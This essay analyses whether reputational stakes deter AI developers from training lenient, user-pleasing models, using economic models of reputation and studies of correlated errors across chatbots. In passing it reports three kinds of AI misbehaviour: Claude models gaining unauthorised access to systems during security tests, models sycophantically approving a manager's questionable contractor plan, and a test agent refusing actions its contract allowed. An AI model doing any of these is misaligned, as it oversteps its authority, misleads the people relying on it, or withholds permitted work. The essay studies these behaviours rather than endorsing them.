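The best evidence would come from real conversations, but only the developers have the logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates what a company can do with such records. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, and discovered the omission only while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced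 AI models.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. These records came largely from the company's own testing and training. A developer could similarly search customers' conversations for lenient judgments, as far as its privacy commitments allow. This would measure leniency in actual use, where there is no test for the model to detect. The fourth incident also suggests that a company searches more carefully when an outsider will review the same material.

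### Testing a model against its developer's own standard

A developer can respond to a seven-point gap by saying that contractor status is debatable and that each answer was a reasonable view. This defence is weaker if the developer has already published how its model should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Editions from 2025 stated that the factual content of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and that the model should not change its position just to agree with the user. A paired test can check this without anyone settling whether the drivers are employees, because a model that answers yes to the manager and no to the driver on the same facts has broken the standard whichever answer is right.

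The more specific a standard is, the more a tester can check. People can easily disagree about whether a model has kept a general commitment to honesty. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) proposes writing an AI agent's duties into a contract in terms that an observer can verify. For example, the agent may not let a seller's payments influence its recommendations without disclosing them. Greenwood told OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to act under such a contract in 47 test scenarios. A grading model, which may have biases of its own, passed it on 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones. In a typical failure, gpt-4o-mini refused to do something the contract allowed.

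The perfect business score is weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that fails one scenario in five would still have about a 21% chance of passing all seven. Greenwood also cautions that the results describe these scenarios and not agents in general. More important for the drivers, most of these duties protect the user. Only three scenarios could test whether the agent put the law ahead of company policy, and it passed all three.

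The developers of the big chatbots promise much less in their consumer terms. When Greenwood surveyed the terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026, all four placed the risk of relying on an answer on the user. Google tells people in its terms not to rely on its services for legal advice. Someone who shows that a model has breached its developer's published standard may therefore embarrass the developer but have no claim under the contract, and the standard deters leniency only if the embarrassment does the developer serious harm.

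### Who has a reason to test and publish

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, study who would do this work by means of a game between developers, regulators, users and commentators, such as journalists. A commentator can investigate a developer at a cost c and will then always give users the right recommendation. Or the commentator can guess and be wrong with probability w. A right recommendation brings a reputational benefit b, and a wrong one brings a reputational loss d. If a share y of users follow the recommendations, investigating is worthwhile when

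y × w × (b + d) > c.

The left-hand side is what a commentator gains by avoiding wrong guesses. It equals 3 if all users listen, guesses are wrong half the time, b is 5 and d is 1. The commentator would then investigate if doing so cost 0.5, but not if it cost 5.

If commentators always report accurately on developers, the developers in this game learn to build safe products even without an effective regulator. If being right or wrong makes little difference to commentators, accurate reporting collapses and unsafe development increases. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that the cost of investigating is a key parameter. This is encouraging, because asking a model a few thousand questions is surely cheaper than finding a whistleblower at a law firm.

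The game also assumes that an unsafe product is never worth more to its user than a safe one, so users who learn the truth stay away. That assumption doesn't fit the parcel company, which may prefer a lenient model. A published leniency rate could even attract customers like this. Test results will hurt a developer only if they reach customers who want strict advice, or others whose opinion affects its business.

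Some people have their own reasons to test models. A trade union or a tax authority loses money when a model is lenient about contractors, and it could ask the model the manager's question, which it could never ask the company's lawyers. Academics get credit for publishing, but probably much less for the tenth repetition of a test than for the first, and models have to be tested repeatedly. Rivals can also gain from comparisons. Alibaba employees helped write *DLawBench*, and they published it even though the company's best model came only sixth. The developer can test most cheaply, but it can publish only the good results.

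Incident-reporting laws do little to fill this gap. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Both laws focus on grave events. California's covers, for example, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and the EU's covers serious harm to health, property or infrastructure. The EU definition also includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which might extend to some employment cases. But a model that gives slightly too generous advice about contractor status thousands of times may never cause an event that anyone has to report.

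Outside reviewers with privileged access can see some of what the public can't. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. It shared related non-public material with METR, whose *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In October 2026, another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined the part of Anthropic's August report that deals with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

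The terms of the October review gave Anthropic a good deal of control. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the company's internal report and needed Anthropic's permission to publish, which Anthropic gave without redacting anything. They described their own work as relatively lightweight. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to assess Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic could edit the summary.

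METR has since obtained better terms. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still remove confidential details. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions. METR said publicly in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

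An evaluator who needs a company's invitation has some reason to stay on good terms with it, as an auditor does. METR worked on Mythos 5.1 without pay, so it had no fee to lose, but it still needed access. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so people would likely notice if a signatory excluded them altogether. These METR reviews cover catastrophic risks and AI-driven research, not everyday legal advice. Reviewers with similar access to customer conversations could count lenient judgments directly, but a developer would first have to grant them access for that purpose.

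## One developer reputation covers every judgment

If someone did count a model's lenient judgments and publish the total, it would damage the developer's reputation, which also helps sell everything else the developer makes. This is a pooled reputation, meaning one shared by many separate judgments, products or people. The parcel company's manager and a programmer who pays for help with code both rely on it.

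A developer has far more to lose than any law firm because a single reputation covers all of its AI's answers. But there are so many answers that each one puts very little of that reputation at risk.

### A very large name behind a billion answers

In training a model, the developer in effect chooses between a strict policy and a lenient one. Let N be the number of vetting judgments the model gives while the policy lasts, and g the average gain per judgment from the lenient policy. Leniency then gains N × g. Let q be the chance that the policy comes to light, V the developer's value, and f the share of that value it would then lose. The expected loss is q × f × V, so strictness is the better policy while

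g < (q × f × V) / N.

The right-hand side is the value of strictness per judgment. To use invented figures, if V is $1.75 trillion, q is 10%, f is 1% and N is 1 billion, the expected loss is $1.75 billion, so strictness is worth $1.75 per judgment.

In the earlier example, each lenient answer earned the developer $50. If a policy makes one more answer in a hundred lenient, the developer gains an average of 50 cents per judgment, which is too little to make leniency worthwhile. If the policy makes four more in a hundred lenient, the average gain is $2 per judgment, which is enough.

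The law firm in the first example had a reputation worth $20 million. If it gives 1,000 opinions, each has $20,000 of reputation behind it. The developer is worth 87,500 times as much but gives a million times as many judgments, so each has only $1,750 behind it. If the policy came to light, the developer would lose 1% of its value, or $17.50 per judgment.

The table shows what strictness is worth per judgment for other invented values of q and f, with V and N unchanged.

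| Chance that the policy comes to light (q) | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.0175 | $0.175 | $1.75 |
| 10% | $0.175 | $1.75 | $17.50 |
| 50% | $0.875 | $8.75 | $87.50 |
| 100% | $1.75 | $17.50 | $175 |

Raising q tenfold has the same effect as raising f tenfold. If a tester were certain to run and publish a study, and had an 80% chance of catching a lenient model, the value of strictness would rise to $14 a judgment with f still at 1%. But f would probably fall, because a table showing a leniency rate of 3% instead of 2%, though easy to produce, might bother very few customers. A newspaper story about ruined drivers could do serious damage, but is unlikely to appear.

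Whether $1.75 is a lot depends on how much a large developer earns. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate, if the billion judgments take a year, leniency has to raise revenue by about 2.6% before it pays, and by more once the cost of serving the extra users is included. That doesn't seem out of reach for a policy that users like. But the experiments described earlier suggest that developers may already give users about as much agreement as they want, in which case the gain from more leniency would be small.

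The gain from leniency grows with every judgment, but the loss is capped. At 50 cents a judgment, the gain exceeds an expected loss of $1.75 billion after 3.5 billion judgments. Heavy use favours leniency somewhat less than this suggests, because more judgments also give outsiders more chances to notice the policy, so q should rise with N. A developer is probably also worth more if people consult its model more often. If V grew in proportion to N, the value of strictness per judgment would stay the same.

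Even so, shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, however much the policy costs drivers and tax authorities. V also overstates how much value depends on trust. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares, and a scandal about employment advice wouldn't make that money disappear.

### What customers of one product learn from another

The share f depends largely on whether customers of one product change their minds when another fails. *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality* (Wernerfelt, 1988) treats a brand name shared by several products as a bond, a sum that the seller forfeits if it breaks its word. A firm that puts an established name on a new product risks losing sales of the old one if the new one disappoints, so buyers have some reason to trust the new product. On this view, a developer that adds legal guidance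 to a popular coding tool risks losing coding revenue if the guidance is poor.

Hakenes and Peitz (2008), in *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality*, asked when such a bond changes what the firm does. A simplified version of their argument has two products, each worth W in future business. Poor quality saves the firm c on each product, and buyers detect it with probability d. Under separate names, the firm keeps quality high while c < d × W. Now suppose the products share a name and customers desert both if either fails. A firm that cheats on both saves 2c, but loses 2W unless both failures go unnoticed. It keeps quality high while

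c < (2d − d²) × W.

If d is 10%, separate names prevent cheating that saves up to 10% of W, and a shared name prevents cheating that saves up to 19%. Hakenes and Peitz found that sharing a name changes the firm's behavior when the chance of detection is in a middle range. If the chance is very low, even the larger stake is too small to deter cheating, and if it is high, the firm would produce good quality even with separate names.

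The chance that an error is detected varies greatly among a developer's products. A programmer finds out quickly when code doesn't run, and someone who searches for a train time learns at the station if it was wrong, but almost nobody finds out about a lenient vetting judgment. Pooling reputation across products can still make the developer stricter, because a scandal about advice can also lose it coding and search customers. Suppose coding and search are worth nine times as much to the developer as advice. If every customer left after a scandal about advice, the loss would be ten times as large as if advice were sold under a separate name. If only advice customers cared, pooling would add nothing.

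The coding customers have a reason to care, because sycophancy is a general tendency. A model that tells a manager what he wants to hear may also tell a programmer that a risky change to the code is fine. But these customers see the model's code every day and can judge it for themselves, so a news story about delivery drivers adds very little to what they already know. In models of rating agencies with several lines of business, a good name in one line likewise may or may not depend on conduct in another.

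Trust can also spread in the other direction. If a model writes excellent code and finds the right train times, the manager may assume it is also competent in employment law, where he can't check the answer. Good work where errors are easy to see may therefore give the developer some freedom to be lenient where they are hard to see. This is probably the greatest weakness of a pooled reputation, because customers trust the vetting judgments on the basis of a different kind of work.

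Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, studied groups whose members act separately, such as a firm's employees. Outsiders see each member's record imperfectly, so they also judge the member by what they know of the group. They could ignore the group's reputation if they saw every record perfectly. But members have little reason to behave well unless outsiders can see at least part of what each one does, because one person's conduct hardly changes the reputation of a large group.

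A developer is better placed than Tirole's groups in one respect, because the company sets the policy for all its answers and bears the whole loss to its reputation. But within the company, a team that managers reward for keeping chat users happy gets the credit for a more agreeable model, while most of the damage from a scandal might fall on the coding and search teams. Sharing one reputation then makes leniency more likely unless senior managers watch for it. Like everyone else, they have trouble noticing lenient judgments, although they at least have the logs.

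Tirole also showed how a group's bad reputation can persist after the people who earned it have left. Newcomers to a distrusted group gain less from honesty because outsiders expect the worst of them, so they too behave badly and confirm the suspicion. A single period of bad behavior can trap the group in this cycle. A developer could face the same problem if customers assumed that all its chatbots flatter them, because they would then give it no credit for making the next one strict.

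### How a good name fades

In Klein and Leffler's model, customers hear of every fraud, so an honest firm can keep its good name for ever. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that this changes when customers see conduct only through noisy signals. In their model, a long-lived player is either committed to some demanding behaviour or an ordinary player who imitates it only when that pays. The ordinary player can't keep up the imitation for ever, and the others eventually become almost certain that the player is ordinary.

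Suppose customers think there is a 99% chance that a developer is committed to strictness. Then a case of leniency becomes public, and such a case is twice as likely if the developer isn't committed. Customers should lower their estimate to about 98%. If they had started at 50%, the same case would have lowered their estimate to 33%.

As with the trusted agent in the Confidence Game, one bad case does little damage to a good reputation, which makes it tempting for a developer to take less care. But taking less care produces more bad cases. Ten pieces of evidence like the first, with nothing to offset them, would lower the estimate from 99% to 9%. Customers eventually learn the truth, but the developer benefits from its reputation for some time before they do.

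The theorem concerns the very long run, and a patient player can benefit from a good reputation for many periods before losing it. A reputation for strict vetting could take especially long to lose. In the earlier example of a million judgments, three public cases raised the estimated probability that a model was too lenient only from 50% to 55%. At that pace, a developer could loosen its policy and keep its reputation for strictness for years, and its investors and managers may well leave in that time.

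Reputations can last if customers are never quite sure that they are still dealing with the same kind of firm. Mailath and Samuelson (2001), in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, described a market in which an inept owner may quietly take over a competent firm. A competent firm therefore keeps working hard to show that this hasn't happened. New versions of a model could have a similar effect, because each release gives customers a reason to reassess the model and the developer a reason to impress them, at least in the tasks they check.

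### A new version or a new name

When a developer releases a new model, it can also easily answer an old scandal by saying that the fault was in the previous version and has been fixed. A legal adviser can hardly say that about himself a month after a disastrous opinion. The developer's claim may well be true, and the model that gave the bad answer may no longer be on sale by the time anyone has investigated.

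If customers believe the developer, the loss lasts only until the next release. With f at 1%, a permanent loss takes $17.5 billion off the developer's value. Losing 1% of its business for three months costs the developer at most $168 million, based on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which is less than a hundredth as much. With q at 10% and a billion judgments, the value of strictness falls from $1.75 a judgment to less than 2 cents.

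Users do seem to judge Claude version by version. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth in Anthropic's third quarter partly to people disliking three successive versions of its Opus model, and expects growth to pick up again in the fourth. He also mentions strong competition and the time of year, so this is weak evidence about any one cause. The complaint was also about how useful the models were, which users notice for themselves. But the dislike apparently cost the company money while it lasted, and the recovery he expects would fit a reputation that resets with a new version.

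Customers shouldn't be too quick to disregard a developer's record when it releases a new version of a model. Successive versions usually come from the same company, with similar training methods and the same commercial reasons to please. A new model has almost no record of its own, so by Tirole's logic customers should judge it by its predecessors. A developer that wants its new version judged separately could let an independent tester ask both versions the old questions and some new ones.

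Sellers who can abandon their names are harder to discipline. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model autonomous AI agents that sell services in markets where anyone can open a new account, such as those on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). They build on work by Friedman and Resnick, who showed that when people can change names freely, honest newcomers have to put up with distrust.

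In this model, clients entrust more business to agents with better reputation scores and longer track records. In each period, an agent can work honestly for a fee, or take part of the clients' money and start again with a damaged or new identity. The temptation to cheat is the value of cheating minus the value of staying honest, counting future payoffs in both.

In the numerical examples, an honest agent earns a fee of 6% of the business it handles, while a cheat can take 70%. Re-entering the market costs 0.05, where 1 is the business of an agent with a perfect record. If the agent values each period at 95% of the one before, staying honest with a perfect record is worth 0.06/(1 − 0.95), or 1.20. The value of cheating depends on how much business a new identity attracts.

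If a new account attracts only 1%, as in Gatta and colleagues' baseline, cheating is worth about 0.66, and the agent stays honest. If it attracts more than about 11%, cheating is worth more than 1.20, because the agent can keep opening accounts and cheating new clients. These results follow from a formula they derive for the limiting case in which reputations hardly change from one period to the next. Reputation therefore fails to deter cheating when clients give newcomers a fair amount of business and agents can easily return under new identities. Requiring an agent to post a deposit that it forfeits for misconduct makes cheating less attractive, but also ties up honest agents' money.

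A better reputation can increase the temptation to cheat, because it brings in more money to steal. In the same limiting case, with no deposit, this happens when the 70% of the business that a cheat can take exceeds the value of the honest fees the same business would bring in forever. If the agent values each period at 95% of the one before, those fees are worth 120% of the business, so a better reputation makes the agent more careful. At 90%, they are worth only 60%, so a better reputation increases the temptation. An impatient agent with an excellent record may therefore be a worse risk than it looks.

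A developer can't easily disappear like this. It has contracts, staff, computing commitments and a business registered under its own name. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that companies must file before selling shares to the American public, lists its chief executive and president and shows that the seven founders will together control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. If the company reappeared under another name with the same founders and models, everyone would recognize it.

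Even a change of owner doesn't remove a bad reputation. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is now a subsidiary of the rocket company SpaceX. In a notorious episode in 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* describes how SpaceX now has to warn its investors about Grok.

But a developer that can't easily shed its name may also keep much of its reputation after misconduct. Gatta and colleagues prove that, if the value of future business at each level of reputation is held fixed, an agent is more tempted to misbehave when more of its reputation would survive, because it has less to lose. After a scandal about lenient advice, a large developer would keep its contracts, its record in coding and most of its users.

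### What developers tell their investors

Before a company can sell shares to the public, American law requires it to list what could go wrong. Anthropic filed its list in October 2026 and SpaceX in May, and both mention reputation. Anthropic's list is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for the one Meta filed when it went public, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

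The length of the risk section in Anthropic's filing is weak evidence of how worried the company is. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, notes that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* points out that these warnings also protect a company from lawsuits and don't mean that it expects each outcome. They do show how managers and their lawyers think a loss of reputation could reduce the company's revenue.

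Anthropic tells investors that its models could develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents and "reputational harm". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) adds that the company courts business customers by emphasising how seriously it takes safety. This should make f larger for Anthropic than for a developer that promises less, for the same reason that McLennan and Park's reputable auditors had more to lose than the disreputable ones. But the company gets much of its revenue from a few customers and distribution channels, and the customers include Microsoft and SpaceX. Such firms have their own lawyers and may not care much about a chatbot's lenient answer to a parcel company.

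One of Anthropic's warnings directly links reputation to lost sales, and the cause is the company's refusal to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because those purposes could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then declared the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation.

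*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay purchases or decide against them. The dispute is about what Anthropic allows, not the legal advice its models give, but it shows that strictness can lose a developer business. The loss from being known as lenient therefore has to be counted net of the business that leniency keeps, as it is for human gatekeepers.

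SpaceX's case is almost the reverse, because the company deliberately sells a less restrained product. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes among the risks to the business. An extract in a forum thread started by newsomix9xl (2026) warns that these modes could bring "reputational damage" and "user or advertiser backlash". PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the company describing them as "more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings".

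SpaceX evidently knew that the modes could hurt its name and offered them anyway. It may expect the extra users to be worth more than the damage, so that N × g is greater than q × f × V. Or it may think that people who buy rocket launches and satellite internet don't care what Grok says, in which case f is small. Regulators could still make the damage spread. Satter, Wang and Dastin report that SpaceX warned investors of "loss of access to certain markets" after allegations that people had used its AI products to create sexual images without consent. They add that it was unclear whether the loss would affect all of SpaceX or only xAI.

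SpaceX also warns that statements by Elon Musk and his other companies could help or hurt its business even when they are unrelated to it. The same reputation therefore reflects Musk's opinions as well as a chatbot and a rocket business. With so many other influences, a few lenient vetting judgments will rarely be the reason that reputation changes.

These filings describe harm as a risk to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. The omission follows from the filing's purpose, which is to inform investors, and reputation has the same limitation.

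Anthropic also warns that an incident involving any company's advanced AI could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", even if Anthropic's own models did no harm. Rival developers would then share some of the same reputation. If five developers of equal size each lost 1% of their value over one company's lenient model, that company would bear only a fifth of the total loss, and the four that didn't choose its policy would bear the rest.

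## Errors shared across copies and across developers

Anthropic warned its investors that it could share the blame for a rival's mistake. Competing models may also make the same mistake. If the parcel company's manager doubts the first chatbot's answer and asks a competitor's chatbot, the second may approve the plan too, and then neither developer looks unusually lenient.

Errors are correlated when they fall on the same cases more often than independent errors would. Copies of one model naturally have correlated errors. If a thousand parcel companies describe the same arrangement to the same chatbot, most will get the same answer, whereas a thousand law firms would disagree. It is less obvious that models from competing developers would make the same errors, but how often they do matters a great deal for reputation, because customers judge a developer partly by comparing it with its rivals.

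### What ten opinions are worth

Suppose N advisers judge the same cases and are wrong equally often. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two are always wrong together. Averaging the N judgments cancels out some of the error. The variance of the average is that of a single judgment multiplied by (1 + (N − 1)r)/N. With independent errors, the multiplier would be 1/N. The N advisers are therefore worth as much as this number of independent ones:

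N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to simulated markets in which traders bet on the answer to a question and the price combines their views. The traders were small open models, and the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions. The errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten copies are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters.

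Adding copies barely helps, because any number of them is equivalent to at most 1/r independent forecasters, where r is the correlation between their errors. Here that limit is about 1.5. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies of Llama 3.1 8B got between 66% and 70% of the questions right, and a single copy got 70%. Mixing models did somewhat better. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten forecasters were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

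The same correlation, r, determines how useful a second opinion is. If two advisers are each lenient with probability p, and the first gives a lenient answer, the second will also be lenient with probability p + r(1 − p). The last column of the table assumes that p is 3%.

| Correlation (r) | Ten opinions count as | Limit for any number of opinions | Chance that a second adviser repeats a lenient answer |
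|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | none | 3% |
| 0.20 | 3.6 | 5 | 22% |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 42% |
| 0.56 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 57% |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 69% |

Averaging one model's repeated answers to the same question removes only part of its error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when models made rough estimates of unknown quantities, repeated answers from one model scattered almost independently around its usual answer, so averaging would remove the scatter. But the usual answer was often wrong. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, compared with about 0.59 for answers from two different models.

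*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains mathematically when rerunning the same method can help. Training again may avoid a mistake that comes from chance in the training process, but if the mistake comes from a gap in the data, every model trained on that data is likely to make it. Suppose one document in a thousand covers a certain kind of employment arrangement. A random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and every model trained on that sample would have the same gap. With five times as many documents, the chance falls below 1%. Real training sets are far larger, but they may still contain little about an unusual contract in a small country.

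### Rival models with the same blind spots

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, a public ranking by test scores, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% at random.

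Models from the same company shared more errors than other models did. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are harder to catch by comparing one model with another.

Most of the models in that study are now obsolete. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models as judges picking the better of two replies. On 400 pairs of replies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, and the three were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

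Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another. The models shared so many errors that the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Across three datasets of this general kind, the figure was 2.2 to 2.5 for the models, compared with a rough estimate of 4.0 to 5.8 for ten human annotators. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would almost never have been wrong. Each of the three most closely correlated pairs joined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini.

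Even these figures may make a group of models look safer than it is, because they rest on the average correlation between pairs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs predicted shared failure on only about 2%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and models that all fail a mathematics problem may give different wrong answers. But whether a plan is allowed is a yes-or-no question, so if every model is wrong, they have all given the same answer.

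By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the deviations of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while a group of lower-ranked models averaged 0.90. Kohli found Claude and Gemini to be the closest pair of all, so the result depends on the task and the measure. None of these studies measured vetting judgments.

A more basic objection is that models may fail together because some questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues used. Once they allowed questions to differ in difficulty, the excess agreement shrank a great deal and became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

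The study doesn't conclude that the models are independent. Its method infers each question's difficulty from the models' answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the method treats the questions they miss as hard. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between the models seemed to vanish, and it returned as models from other companies were added. The researchers say they can't tell from the first leaderboard whether the models are independent or too alike for the method to detect their correlation. On the second leaderboard, which has more varied models, they find some excess agreement.

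Difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the shared errors. Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among 100 human annotators and found that differences in it explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how smaller models did. Adjusting for it left the correlation among the leading models almost unchanged on the first set of pairs and slightly lower on the safety pairs.

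The explanation for a shared error matters less for the developers' reputations than for the science. Even if contractor status is a hard question for AI models, the manager still gets a yes from all of them. It does matter whether a careful human expert would also have got it wrong, because outsiders will rightly excuse a mistake that anyone could have made.

Sycophancy is another likely source of shared errors that tests of general knowledge don't measure. If rival models are all biased in the user's favor, as they were in Conlon and Schwardmann's tests, they should tend to err by judging a manager's plan too leniently.

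Training on human preferences may contribute to shared errors, though the evidence is mixed. Begin and colleagues found that the correlation between copies of one small model was 0.56 before such training and 0.80 after it. Hossain and colleagues trained several small judges with a related method, and the correlation between them fell slightly.

### A second opinion exposes less

Asking another chatbot is one of the easiest ways to discover that an answer was lenient. If errors were independent and both models were lenient 3% of the time, the second would flag 97% of the first one's lenient answers. At a correlation of 0.56, it would flag only 43%. The 0.56 figure comes from a different task, so this example is only illustrative, but any sizeable correlation greatly reduces the chance that a customer notices a lenient answer.

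Choosing a model from an unrelated family may do little to help a manager avoid errors that both models make. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this with 15 open models, reading each model's verdict on true and false claims from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

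Two models can accept the same false claim by coincidence or because they share a weakness. If each accepts a share p of false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is p² + r × p(1 − p). Lowering r reduces only the second term, while lowering p usually reduces both. The manager would therefore do better with a second model that is more accurate than with one that is merely different.

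Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require a lawyer. The tester puts a claim and its opposite to both models separately. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, since only one claim can be true. A sycophantic model might well fail this check by agreeing both that the drivers can be contractors and that they must be employees. The check resembles the paired tests described earlier. It misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. After the researchers corrected for a general tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers.

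Correlated errors also make it risky to let models grade one another, which a tester may want to do because lawyers are expensive. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the answer key. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had given the same answer. The overrating was especially large for models from the judge's own company.

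Suppose a model and its grader are each lenient in 3% of cases, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. The grader would catch 43% of the model's lenient answers and report a leniency rate of 1.3%. If the model never cleared an unlawful plan, the grader would mark it as too strict more often, on the full 3% of plans that the grader wrongly clears. A developer that made its model stricter than the rest of the industry could get a lower score as a result.

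Adding more graders doesn't solve this. Kohli tried several ways of combining the nine verdicts, and the dependable ones recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues had more success by mixing strong and weak models. The leading models shared few errors with small open ones, and adding five small models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Lawyers are still likely to be the graders who know the law best and share the fewest errors with the models.

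### No developer looks worse than its rivals

When several models clear the same unlawful plan, people may blame the question rather than the developers. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, described a similar effect among investment managers. A manager who cares about his reputation may ignore what he knows and copy others, which can be rational for him even though it is bad for society. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sums up the reason as "share the blame".

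Their argument assumes that able managers see some of the same information, while poor ones see unrelated noise. That shared information can be misleading, and then the able managers all make the same mistake. An observer who sees two managers make the same mistake therefore can't rule out that both are able.

This simplified version uses invented numbers. Each of two managers is equally likely to be able or poor. Able managers all see the same evidence, which misleads them 20% of the time, and poor managers guess. An observer starts with a 50% estimate that the first manager is able, then sees how both decisions turn out.

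| Outcome for the first manager | Chance that he is able |
|---|---|
| Wrong, and so is the other | 46% |
| Wrong, while the other is right | 13% |
| Right, and so is the other | 65% |
| Right, while the other is wrong | 53% |

Being wrong harms the first manager's reputation very little if the other manager is wrong too. He also gets more credit for being right if the other is right too. This is because two able managers never disagree in this example, so any disagreement shows that at least one of them is poor.

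Developers may be in a similar position. If only one model advises parcel companies that contractor status is fine, its developer looks careless. If all the leading models give the same advice, their developers can reasonably reply that the law is unclear. A developer that suspects the usual advice is too lenient also has less reason to change it, because a model stricter than all the others will look wrong to many customers until a court settles the matter. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when the large rating agencies misjudged the same mortgage securities.

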